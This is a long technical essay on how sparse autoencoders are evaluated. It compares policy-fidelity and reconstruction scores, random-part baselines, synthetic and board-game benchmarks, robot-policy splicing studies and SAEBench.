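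An SAE can score well without useful features if it has enough features to memorise particular inputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this in a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads a layer's input and predicts its output. The layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list, and the transcoder normally learns one feature for each number's positive values and one for its negative values. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that input, which output all three ones at once.

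The output was right, but the original layer doesn't treat that input specially. Memorising the input improves sparsity because one active feature replaces three. Olah found that memorisation requires both repeated data and pressure for sparsity, and that adding a loss term for matching the layer's derivatives largely prevents it. The note is explicitly preliminary and describes a toy problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in another toy model, where sparse replacements turned multi-step computations into sums of single-step ones with the same behaviour.

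### A prediction head is not a splicing test

Some SAEs learn to predict the agent's outputs without any splicing. The clearest example is the SAE in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees a board of nine objects and sorts them into four buckets. A hidden rule matches each shape to a bucket, and the agent's only feedback is whether the game accepts each move. The two possible rules match each shape to different buckets, so the agent can identify the rule from one rejected guess.

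The SAE trained on activations saved from the agent's games. In the notation used so far, its loss is

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1 + \alpha \|G(f(x)) - \ell\|^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

The terms are for reconstruction, sparsity, and predicting the agent's logits $\ell$. The added head $G$ is a linear layer that is trained together with the SAE and isn't part of the agent.

A low third term means that we can read the agent's logits from the features. It doesn't mean that the agent would act the same way after splicing, because the two tests send the features along different paths:

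- **Added head:** features → $G$ → predicted logits
- **Splicing:** features → decoder → $\hat{x}$ → the agent's own remaining layers → logits

For instance, $G$ could turn the four action features from the maze into the right logits even if their decoder directions were zero. The head's output would be perfect, but no information about the action would reach the spliced agent.

The opposite can happen when several of the agent's layers follow the SAE, because those layers may recover the right action from $\hat{x}$ by a nonlinear computation that a linear head can't copy.

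If only a linear output layer follows the SAE, the head could match the spliced agent's logits exactly by applying the same weights as the decoder and output layer combined. The best possible head's squared logit error is therefore no higher than the spliced agent's, and the head's accuracy may make the SAE look more faithful than it is.

The head is a probe, a small model that predicts some property from a network's activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes predicting a property this way from showing that the network uses it. The Game of Hidden Rules study reports neither the head's accuracy nor a splicing test, so we don't know how well this SAE does on either.

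The study does test the features. For each concept, such as "the agent chose bucket 2", it selects the features that reliably indicate the concept and measures how often at least one of them is active when the concept is present. It averages this rate over a range of thresholds for "reliably", from 30% to 98% precision. On 10,000 held-out examples, the average was a perfect 1.000 for the bucket concepts and 0.824 for the shape concepts.

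The bucket score is weak evidence, since the bucket is part of the action and the third loss term trained the features to predict the action. Four features that only identified the bucket would also score 1.000. The score also doesn't penalize false alarms. Even when every feature in a bucket's group was at least 80% precise, that bucket was the chosen one only 51% of the time that any of them was active.

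The shape score is better evidence. Each bucket receives one shape under one rule and a different shape under the other, so a feature that only identifies the bucket would predict the shape correctly roughly half the time. That is precise enough for the lower standards but not the higher ones, and would give a score of $(0.50 - 0.30)/(0.98 - 0.30) \approx 0.29$. The SAE scores much higher, at 0.824, so its features contain more information than the bucket alone. For example, one feature is active when the agent starts a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that is right about half the time.

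We can't tell where this extra information came from. The reconstruction term alone might have produced it, and the study has no SAE trained without the head for comparison.

### SAEs with random parts

The maze example shows what is possible, but not whether ordinary evaluations give high scores to poor features in practice. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on real language models by training SAEs that weren't allowed to learn some of their parts. They built three baselines:

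- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which means staying within about 37 degrees.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random and never change, so only the activation thresholds and the decoder can train.

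The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs. This variant of TopK fixes the average number of active features per token, here at 160, instead of fixing the number for each token. "Editing" is the RAVEL test of whether one fact can be changed without changing related facts.

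| | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On interpretability, again scored by language models, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

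Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. I'd put it more weakly, because no single baseline did well on everything.

The headline figure for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse on editing, and the one for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on probing. Across the models and layers tested for significance, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, the gaps are small given how severely the other SAEs were restricted.

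The results also vary by layer and model. With BatchTopK at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the best baseline scored 0.758 on single-feature probing, against 0.806 for the fully trained SAE. Shi and colleagues point out that the editing test is informative only at layer 12 of Gemma, because editing scores at layer 19 and on Llama-3-8B were all close to 0.5.

It also matters which part of a baseline is random, because probing and interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their good scores on these tests are little evidence that random features can pass. The frozen encoder is the better control, and it did worse. It had the lowest single-feature probing score in the table, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Unlike these tests, editing uses the decoder, so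 the soft-frozen SAE's editing score of 0.728 is more surprising.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from a very large set of nearly random directions, though they haven't confirmed this. In one ordinary SAE, the variance explained was 0.80 after 5% of training and 0.86 at the end, yet at the 5% point most directions were still close to where they started.

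They also measured policy fidelity, using KL divergence and cross-entropy after splicing. SAEs with a frozen decoder or a frozen encoder did modestly worse than fully trained SAEs. SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. So an SAE with nearly random directions can score competitively on policy fidelity even without being trained on outputs.

All the baselines were trained to minimise reconstruction error under some form of sparsity constraint, not on outputs, so these experiments don't show how much KL training would help an SAE with random directions. In the ideal case, it couldn't make KL worse, because the earlier inequality holds for any fixed family of SAEs, including those with a frozen decoder. Output training could therefore improve KL even when the feature directions can't be trained.

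*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* uses a control that randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on random Pythia models got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models.

### Known features

Nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found the right features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also made synthetic data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0, and counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned feature was above 0.8.

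When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK, for example, recovered three. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the task was possible. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

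These SAEs had no policy to match, so the result is about reconstruction. It shows that an SAE, even one with the right size and sparsity, can do fairly well on its training objective without finding the features that generated the data.

That doesn't make the reconstruction score uninformative. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a more realistic synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, the four kinds of SAE came in the same order on variance explained as on similarity to the true features:

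| | Variance explained | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

The better reconstructions came with better features here, though four SAEs are too few to establish a rule. A score can be useful for ranking SAEs but unreliable for judging whether any of them found the right features. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the fully trained one.

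### What a weak baseline's success means

If an SAE with random parts scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score alone can't show that the trained features are meaningful, though they may still be. Korznikov and colleagues accept this, and present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than of SAEs in general.

The maze example likewise shows that an SAE can have perfect policy fidelity even if its features explain nothing, but it doesn't show that policy-trained SAEs usually learn such features.

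Other tests do separate trained features from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers edited a few SAE features to try to change GPT-2 small's answer on the two-name task. SAEs with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones.

The survey also covers a chess experiment in which researchers used the rules of the game to list properties to look for, such as which piece is on which square. They then reconstructed the board from SAE features that reliably indicated these properties. The best SAEs trained on a chess-playing model scored 0.85, while SAEs trained on a random model with the same architecture scored 0.01. Simple linear probes on the chess model's activations scored 0.98, so even the best SAEs missed some of what the model represented.

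## Is reconstruction error a neutral judge?

Objective leakage also affects reconstruction error. Scoring all SAEs on reconstruction error instead of policy fidelity removes the policy-trained SAE's advantage but gives the same kind of advantage to the reconstruction-trained SAE. The earlier inequality applies in both directions, and new test data removes neither advantage. In the game-playing and language-model results above, two reasonable scores ranked the same SAEs in opposite orders.

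### What a reconstruction score can still show

A score is most informative when an SAE does well on something its training didn't target. Suppose a policy-trained SAE has the lower KL divergence and also matches its rival on reconstruction, at the same L0. Then it hasn't bought its fidelity by discarding more of the activation. In the formula $\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}e^{\top}(J^{\top}FJ)e$, both SAEs have errors $e$ of about the same size, but the policy-trained one makes its errors in directions that affect the output less. (A tie could also mean that the rival was badly trained, so it helps to know that both had finished improving.)

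More often the policy-trained SAE reconstructs worse, and then its reconstruction score doesn't show whether it lost anything the agent needs. Imagine an agent that carries an activation with a total variance of 4 from one move to the next. Two units of the variance carry information about the current move, one is noise that no later layer uses, and one records the colour of a door that the agent will need to know ten moves later. One SAE drops the noise and another drops the door colour. Both explain 75% of the variance and leave the next move unchanged, so they tie on reconstruction and on KL in the current state, even though only the second has removed information the agent will need.

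This ambiguity comes up with real SAEs. The multi-layer SAE from Zeng and colleagues improved a language model's cross-entropy, but its normalised reconstruction error was 0.24, against 0.13 for an ordinary TopK SAE with the same number of active features. They attribute the extra error to directions in the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. The better cross-entropy partly supports this, since an SAE that had lost a lot of important information would be unlikely to improve predictions. But the model may use information that doesn't help predict the next token of the test text, and losing that would also raise the reconstruction error.

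### Variance is a weighting too

A few directions can dominate reconstruction error, because squared error counts all directions equally and activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. This comes from "massive activations", which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first one in a text.

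If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained is

$$U_{total} = w\,U_{dominant} + (1-w)\,U_{rest}.$$

The SAEs reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible, and the rest of the activation counts for only $1-w$ of the score. On Qwen2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, where $w$ was 97%, an SAE that reproduced only the dominant direction would explain 97% of the variance, leaving 3% for everything else.

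The score also depends on which tokens it includes. Excluding the first token position lowered the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Some public SAEs are much less affected because their training normalises the activations.

Delisle and Tan fix this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same number of active features, this reduced the damage from splicing by up to 44%. The SAEs still trained on reconstruction, so a policy-fidelity score can improve a lot without any training on outputs. A reconstruction-trained baseline without this fix may therefore be easier for a policy-trained SAE to beat than it should be.

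Explained variance is especially risky for comparing SAEs on different networks. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compares SAEs with eight active features on two sizes of the Pythia language model. The larger model's SAE explained more of the variance (96%, compared with 81% for the smaller model's), but splicing it in raised cross-entropy more (by 76%, compared with 66%). The larger model's activations had about 18 times the variance, so its SAE could make bigger errors and still explain a larger share of the variance.

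The evidence for the difference in cross-entropy is weak, since the uncertainty intervals overlap and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. In a later run with 32 active features and ten times the data, the larger model did better on cross-entropy. But one follow-up run supports a similar point within a single model. Training the smaller model's SAE on five times as much text raised its explained variance only from 81% to 86% but halved the added cross-entropy, from 66% to 33%.

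### Errors of equal size

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a model's output more than their size would suggest, using SAEs on GPT-2 small and two million tokens of text. For each token, Gurnee measured the distance between the original activation and its reconstruction, then picked a random point at the same distance from the original, so both had the same squared error. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction produced about 2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as replacing it with the random point, depending on the layer.

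Gurnee ruled out two simple causes of the gap. Shrinkage wasn't responsible, because scaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length barely changed the output. The gap also didn't depend on errors building up across a text, because it remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token.

The quadratic formula suggests a reason for the gap. A random error of length $\epsilon$ spreads its squared length evenly over all $n$ directions, so on average

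$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(J^{\top}FJ\big),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the weights of all the directions. Suppose the later layers respond equally to a third of the directions and ignore the rest. A random error wastes two-thirds of its squared length on directions that don't matter. An error that lies entirely within the sensitive third has three times the KL divergence, which is in the middle of Gurnee's range. Real activations occupy some directions much more than others, and SAE errors probably do too, so a random point may be too gentle a comparison.

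Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They confirmed the gap against random points, but most of it disappeared when they used two comparisons that better match how activations vary: the difference between two real activations from other texts, and the difference between two random vectors with the same variances and correlations as real activations. At layer 6, the SAEs had nearly the same KL as the matched random errors, but the comparison varied considerably between layers, and the paper doesn't explain why.

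*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports that the model is more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions. So the SAE errors were probably no more harmful than is usual for errors within the space that activations occupy. Reconstruction error is still a flawed measure of fidelity, though, because two errors of the same size can differ about fourfold in their effect on the output.

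Policy-trained SAEs show the opposite pattern. Their errors are large, so a reconstruction score would penalise them heavily, but they change the model's output little. Lee and Heimersheim took the direction of each SAE's error at layer 6 and moved the activation increasing distances along it. For reconstruction-trained SAEs, KL rose about as much as it did for the matched random errors. For the output-trained SAEs from Braun and colleagues, KL stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then climbed steeply. That is more than half the average distance between two real activations at this layer, which is about 82.

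SAE errors are also partly systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. Systematic errors can repeatedly push the output in the same direction, whereas independent errors with the same average squared error would partly cancel.

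### Two robot studies

Jin and colleagues' robot results show that explained variance can predict very little about behaviour. They trained SAEs with about 64 active features at several layers of OpenVLA and π0.5. They then ran simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, ten times each, with each SAE spliced in for the whole episode. π0.5 has two parts, a vision-language model and an "action expert" that produces the movements.

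| Network | Layer | Variance explained | Success without SAE | Success with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 0 to 16 | 0.963–0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | 0 to 17 | 0.959–0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

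The highest explained variance in the table occurs with 0% success, and the lowest for π0.5 occurs with 97.2% success. In OpenVLA, the robot still succeeded fairly often only at the last layer tested, even though layers 16 and 24 had slightly better reconstructions. Jin and colleagues point out that an error at layer 31 has the least room to grow before it reaches the output. When they retrained SAEs with new random seeds at two sites, explained variance and success changed little, so an unlucky training run doesn't explain the contrast.

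The scores of 0.999 and 0.998 might partly reflect a dominant direction like the ones Delisle and Tan found. If one direction accounted for 99% of the variance at layer 16 and the SAE reproduced it perfectly, a score of 0.999 would still leave 10% of the remaining variance unexplained. Neither robot study tested this, but Jin and colleagues found that the score for π0.5's vision-language part depended on what they counted. After they excluded text padding and an empty camera input, explained variance ranged from 0.852 to 0.995 across layers.

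Their other explanation is that OpenVLA builds each action from seven choices among discrete bins, while π0.5 outputs continuous numbers. Grant and colleagues came to the same conclusion by comparing OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT, a version with the same seven-billion-parameter backbone but continuous actions. Splicing an SAE into OpenVLA reduced success to zero at every layer except the last. In OpenVLA-OFT, success averaged 80.1% with an SAE, down from 95.4% without one. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight steps of movement at once instead of generating one token after another.

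Continuous actions don't guarantee success, however. Grant and colleagues tested five robot models with continuous actions, using SAEs with 64 active features. This table averages over layers, with the models in order of reconstruction error:

| Model | Normalised error | Success without SAE | Success with SAE | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.002 | 67.3% | 67.2% | −0.1 |
| X-VLA | 0.008 | 95.2% | 50.6% | −44.6 |
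| GR00T N1.5 | 0.010 | 83.9% | 80.0% | −3.9 |
| π0.5, action expert | 0.018 | 89.9% | 81.3% | −8.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.072 | 95.4% | 80.1% | −15.3 |

X-VLA had about a ninth of OpenVLA-OFT's reconstruction error but lost almost three times as many percentage points. Among the other models, larger errors did more harm. Reconstruction error may therefore be a rough guide for some models and badly wrong for others.

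The two studies also got different results for π0.5's action expert. Jin and colleagues found almost no loss of success, while Grant and colleagues found a loss of almost nine points, even though the number of active features was the same and the errors were in a similar range. Their SAEs differed in dictionary size and training, either of which might explain the different results.

### What a reconstruction has to keep

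Grant and colleagues also tested SAEs that discard the differences between action tokens. π0.5's action expert processes 50 of these tokens at once, one for each step of a planned movement. A "per-token" SAE reconstructs each token's activation separately, while a "mean-pooled" SAE averages the 50 activations, reconstructs the average and writes the result to all 50 positions.

If the SAE reconstructs the average perfectly and the score compares only averages, its reconstruction error is zero even though every difference between tokens is lost. This seems to explain how π0.5's success fell to 3.3% despite the high explained variance mentioned earlier. The SAE reconstructed the average well, but the robot couldn't use it. Grant and colleagues say that pooling removed the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

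Pooling was just as damaging in OpenVLA-OFT, where success fell to 7.3%, but made almost no difference in SmolVLA. In X-VLA, the pooled SAE did much better than the per-token one, with 80.4% success against 50.6%. The activations at different action tokens in X-VLA are apparently similar enough for their average to be an adequate substitute.

Even in X-VLA, some information has to stay in its own position. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the robot's instruction with filler words, then restored the intended goal by editing activations in the part of the network that reads the instruction and the camera image, with a different edit at each position. The robot completed the chosen task in 50 of 90 attempts. It completed 54 when the edit followed a per-token SAE, but only two with the mean-pooled SAE and a pooled edit. A reconstruction that is good enough for producing movements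 may lose the instruction, so a single error figure for the whole network can't show whether an SAE has kept the information the robot needs.

A third kind of SAE was trained with an extra loss term that pushed feature values at neighbouring time steps to be similar. On GR00T, this SAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error than the per-token SAE (0.008 against 0.010), but the robot succeeded less often with it (76.2% against 80.0%). Across the robots, the extra term usually made the feature values at neighbouring steps almost identical, which Grant and colleagues think removed information about the current phase of the task.

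### How small errors grow

Most reconstruction scores use states that the original agent visited, but a spliced agent's mistakes soon take it elsewhere. A simple model shows why the consequences vary so much. Let $d_t$ be the robot's distance at step $t$ from where it would have been without the SAE. Suppose the SAE adds an error $b$ at every step, and a fraction $a$ of the existing deviation carries over to the next:

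$$d_{t+1} = a\,d_t + b.$$

With $b$ equal to one millimetre, the deviation after 100 steps depends almost entirely on $a$:

| $a$ | What happens to an existing deviation | Deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | The robot corrects a tenth of it at each step | 10 mm |
| 1.00 | It stays the same | 100 mm |
| 1.02 | It grows by 2% at each step | 312 mm |

In one of Grant and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, moving an object by about a centimetre made a grasp fail. All three robots in the table make the same error at each step, but only the first has much chance of picking anything up.

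Reconstruction error affects $b$, but $a$ depends on the agent and its surroundings. A robot that watches its own hand and adjusts can keep $a$ below one, which may be why π0.5 and SmolVLA can tolerate small errors. But a policy trained to copy successful demonstrations may have seen few examples of how to recover from errors.

In practice $b$ can also grow, because the SAE trained on activations from normal episodes. At the first layer of X-VLA, an SAE trained on one set of simulated tasks had a reconstruction error of 0.010 on those tasks and 0.66 on a different robot and set of tasks. A drifting arm is a much smaller change than a new robot, but it also produces inputs that the SAE has seen less often. Worse reconstructions then lead to worse actions, which lead to even less familiar inputs.

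In OpenVLA's stalls, by contrast, once the robot had almost stopped moving, the camera kept showing nearly the same picture, so the network kept producing near-zero movements. One bad decision at the wrong moment could end the episode, however accurate the SAE had been until then.

Jin and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly, but they switched off one important feature instead of splicing in a whole reconstruction. They used 12 tasks and starting positions from which the unmodified π0.5 succeeded. The success rate was 83.9% when the feature was off for ten steps near the end, 71.1% for thirty steps at the end, 58.3% for thirty steps earlier in the task, and 16.7% for the whole episode.

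Errors that grow over time could explain this, but there are other explanations. A longer intervention is more likely to cover a critical moment such as a grasp, and the researchers chose the earlier thirty steps because the feature was especially active then.

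## Which evaluations can show that the features are better?

We can judge an evaluation by whether the maze SAE with one feature per action would pass it. This SAE reproduces the agent's policy perfectly, but its features don't show why the agent chose an action. If it would pass, then passing the evaluation can't show that another SAE's features are good.

The table orders evaluations by how far they are from the quantity that policy training minimises.

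| Evaluation | What a good score rules out | What it leaves open | Would the maze SAE pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New states from the same distribution | Memorised states | Whether the score reflects anything beyond the training objective | Yes |
| New tasks or opponents | A match that holds only in familiar states | The same | Yes, if the policy still takes the same four forms |
| A different output, such as a value estimate | Features that carry only the action | Whether the features separate the agent's reasons | No |
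| Tests of the features | Depends on the test | Whether the network uses the tested concepts | No, if the test asks about reasons |

Testing against new opponents can reveal lost information that testing on new states from games against the same opponent would miss. Suppose an agent watches for an attack that its opponent in the training games never makes. Policy training does not reward the SAE for keeping that information, and the loss shows up only when a different opponent makes the attack. But the score is still KL divergence, so a policy-trained SAE keeps much of its advantage.

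Many game-playing agents have a second output, the value head, which estimates how well the game will go from the current state. Researchers can train an SAE on the policy alone and then measure how much splicing in its reconstructions changes the value. The maze SAE replaces every state in which the agent goes left with the same stored activation, so the value head gives the same estimate for those states whether the agent is one step from the exit or in a dead end.

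Still, the value is a single number, and an SAE could reproduce it with one or two extra features for "doing well" or "doing badly". We should also expect a policy-trained SAE to be worse at preserving the value than a reconstruction-trained one, which was trained on the whole activation, including whatever the value head uses. It would be more interesting if the policy-trained SAE did better, because the value wasn't in its loss.

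### What a certificate guarantees

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn testing on new data into a formal guarantee. They splice an SAE into a language model, measure three quantities on held-out text, and derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss:

$$\text{original model's loss} \;\le\; \hat R + \hat\epsilon + \Delta\,\hat\eta + \text{sampling margin}$$

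Here $\hat R$ is the spliced model's loss when the SAE may use only features that appeared in a separate calibration sample. $\hat\epsilon$ is the average difference between the original and spliced losses, ignoring sign. $\hat\eta$ is the share of test inputs that need a feature outside the calibration sample, and $\Delta$ is the width of the loss's possible range. Mixing the model's predictions half and half with uniform guessing keeps that range finite. The limit holds with a chosen probability over random draws of test text, and it counts as informative if it is below the loss of uniform guessing.

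At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three measured terms were 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049 bits, which add up to 7.170. The margin for 10,000 test sequences raised the limit to 7.919. This SAE passes because that is well below 16.97, the score for uniform guessing. SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not pass with any amount of text, because their measured terms alone added up to more than 16.97. The layers of GPT-2 small differed much less.

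The guarantee covers only average loss on English web text from the C4 collection. The threshold for passing is also low. At layer 20 of Llama, the limit of 12.6 bits with 450,000 sequences counted as a pass, even though the spliced model's most likely token matched the original's only 36% of the time.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that the certificate doesn't cover what features mean or what they cause. An equivalent certificate for the maze agent would give the one-feature-per-action SAE the best possible result, with $\hat\epsilon$ and $\hat\eta$ both zero. Training on KL should also lower $\hat\epsilon$ in most cases, so a policy-trained SAE would tend to get a better certificate for the same reason it gets a better KL score.

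### Known features

Synthetic data allows the most direct test, which is to compare the autoencoder's features with known ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that builds activations from 16,384 known feature directions. Some features are common and others rare, and many belong to trees in which a child feature can be active only if its more general parent is.

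The benchmark has two scores. One is the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions, as in the earlier synthetic tests. The other measures whether each learned feature is active at the same times as its closest true feature. An SAE can score well on directions but badly on timing. In Chanin's runs, allowing more active features usually made the timing worse but left the directions about the same or slightly better.

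These synthetic tests can't show which training objective is better for real networks. SynthSAEBench generates activations without any later layers, so a researcher would have to invent an output before training an SAE to preserve it. The choice of output could determine which objective scores better, just as the choice of where the true features combined did in Xiao and Wilson's synthetic data.

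Board games are a compromise between synthetic data and ordinary text. The network is a real one that learned its own features, but a program can work out the true position from the moves. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone. They scored SAEs in two ways:

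- **Coverage:** for each property, such as "my knight is on f3", find the single feature that detects it best, then average those features' F1 scores.
- **Board reconstruction:** rebuild each position from features that are at least 95% precise for some property.

The best scores for each method add coverage and Othello to the chess reconstruction results given earlier:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
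|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These tests separate trained models from random ones, and they also detect differences that policy fidelity misses. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on sparsity and loss recovered, but the larger ones had better board scores.

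A newer study finds large differences at similar sparsity. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared eight kinds of SAE on the Othello model, choosing versions with between 184 and 260 active features. Their board reconstruction scores still ran from 0.464 to 0.938. (Cao and colleagues also point out that the coverage code divides by 192 properties when only 128 can count, so no Othello SAE can score above 0.667. If the 2024 figure has the same ceiling, 0.52 is better than it looks.)

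They also tried detecting illegal moves, a task that no SAE was trained for. Their method flags a move if the representation changes less than usual from one move to the next. It scored about 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the features of the best SAE, where 0.5 is chance. Choosing the best of eight SAEs tends to inflate the score slightly, and only some of the eight improved on the raw activations.

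Both studies used SAEs trained to reconstruct activations, so neither shows how policy-trained SAEs would perform. Othello would be a good place to test them. The Othello model learned from random legal moves, so its policy is close to uniform over the legal squares. An SAE near the output could reproduce that policy with one feature per square, active whenever a move there is legal. A legal move must trap a line of opposing discs, but a "d3 is legal" feature usually wouldn't show which way the line runs, so that SAE would have high policy fidelity and a poor board score.

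The main weakness is that researchers choose the properties. A network might represent the position in patterns that don't match individual squares, and an SAE that captured those patterns faithfully would get a lower score.

### Supervised features as a standard

A score for how well features control a network is hard to judge without a standard for good control. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, provide one by building a dictionary from labelled examples. They use the two-name task on GPT-2 small, with prompts like "After Anna and Ben left the café, Ben handed the keys to", where the correct next word is Anna.

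Three facts describe each prompt: who receives the object, whose name appears twice, and which name comes first. The feature for "Anna receives the object" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. Adding a prompt's three features to the overall average approximates its activation well. To change the recipient, the researchers subtract the old recipient's feature and add the new recipient's.

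They then compare SAEs with this dictionary in three ways.

Besides ordinary splicing, they test whether the model can do the task without the reconstruction, by replacing the activation $x$ with the average activation plus the SAE's error, $\bar{x} + (x - \hat{x})$. If the SAE captured everything relevant, the model should now fail. This test is a useful addition to a policy-fidelity score, but the maze SAE would pass it too, because its errors have no effect on the agent's output.

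The control test is to pair each prompt with another that differs in one fact, and try to turn one prompt's activation into the other's by swapping a few SAE features. This doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the features. Swapping one supervised feature for another gave the same prediction as replacing the whole activation more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the name order, and to a small extent the recipient, with up to six feature changes. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more changes, and did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose directions were random and frozen.

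The interpretation test looks for features that match the three facts or combinations of them, then checks whether those features affect the output accordingly. Keeping only the interpretable features of task-trained SAEs often preserved much of the model's performance.

The supervised dictionary also revealed a problem with training SAEs for reconstruction. In one part of the model, both names affected the output by about the same amount, but the recipient's features were slightly larger. Reconstruction-trained SAEs consistently learned features for the recipient's name and mostly missed the repeated one. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the recipient's features, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name.

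Training an SAE on outputs would encourage it to learn both names, since both affect the answer. Makelov and colleagues didn't train one, but a test like this could show a real advantage for policy training. Unlike a lower KL, success on the test would show that the SAE had learned a feature that the network uses and that training on the other objective had missed.

### SAEBench

SAEBench applies eight tests to the same SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues group them under four headings:

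- **Reconstruction:** loss recovered.
- **Interpretability:** scores from a language model, as before.
- **Concept detection:** sparse probing and feature absorption.
- **Disentanglement:** RAVEL, unlearning, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

Sparse probing picks the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a small classifier on those features alone. On Gemma-2-2B, all the SAEs beat the network's raw coordinates, which scored 0.65, but Xiao and Wilson found the reverse on smaller models. They conclude that claims about useful features need comparisons with raw coordinates and with whitened data.

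RAVEL tests interventions. It copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, then checks that other facts about Paris stay the same. The maze SAE would fail a test like this because swapping "left" for "right" changes the action but also overwrites the whole activation, including anything the agent had stored about keys and enemies.

The two deletion tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, set features to zero instead. This is more demanding than steering in one respect, because removing a concept requires finding all the features that carry it, while steering may require changing only a few.

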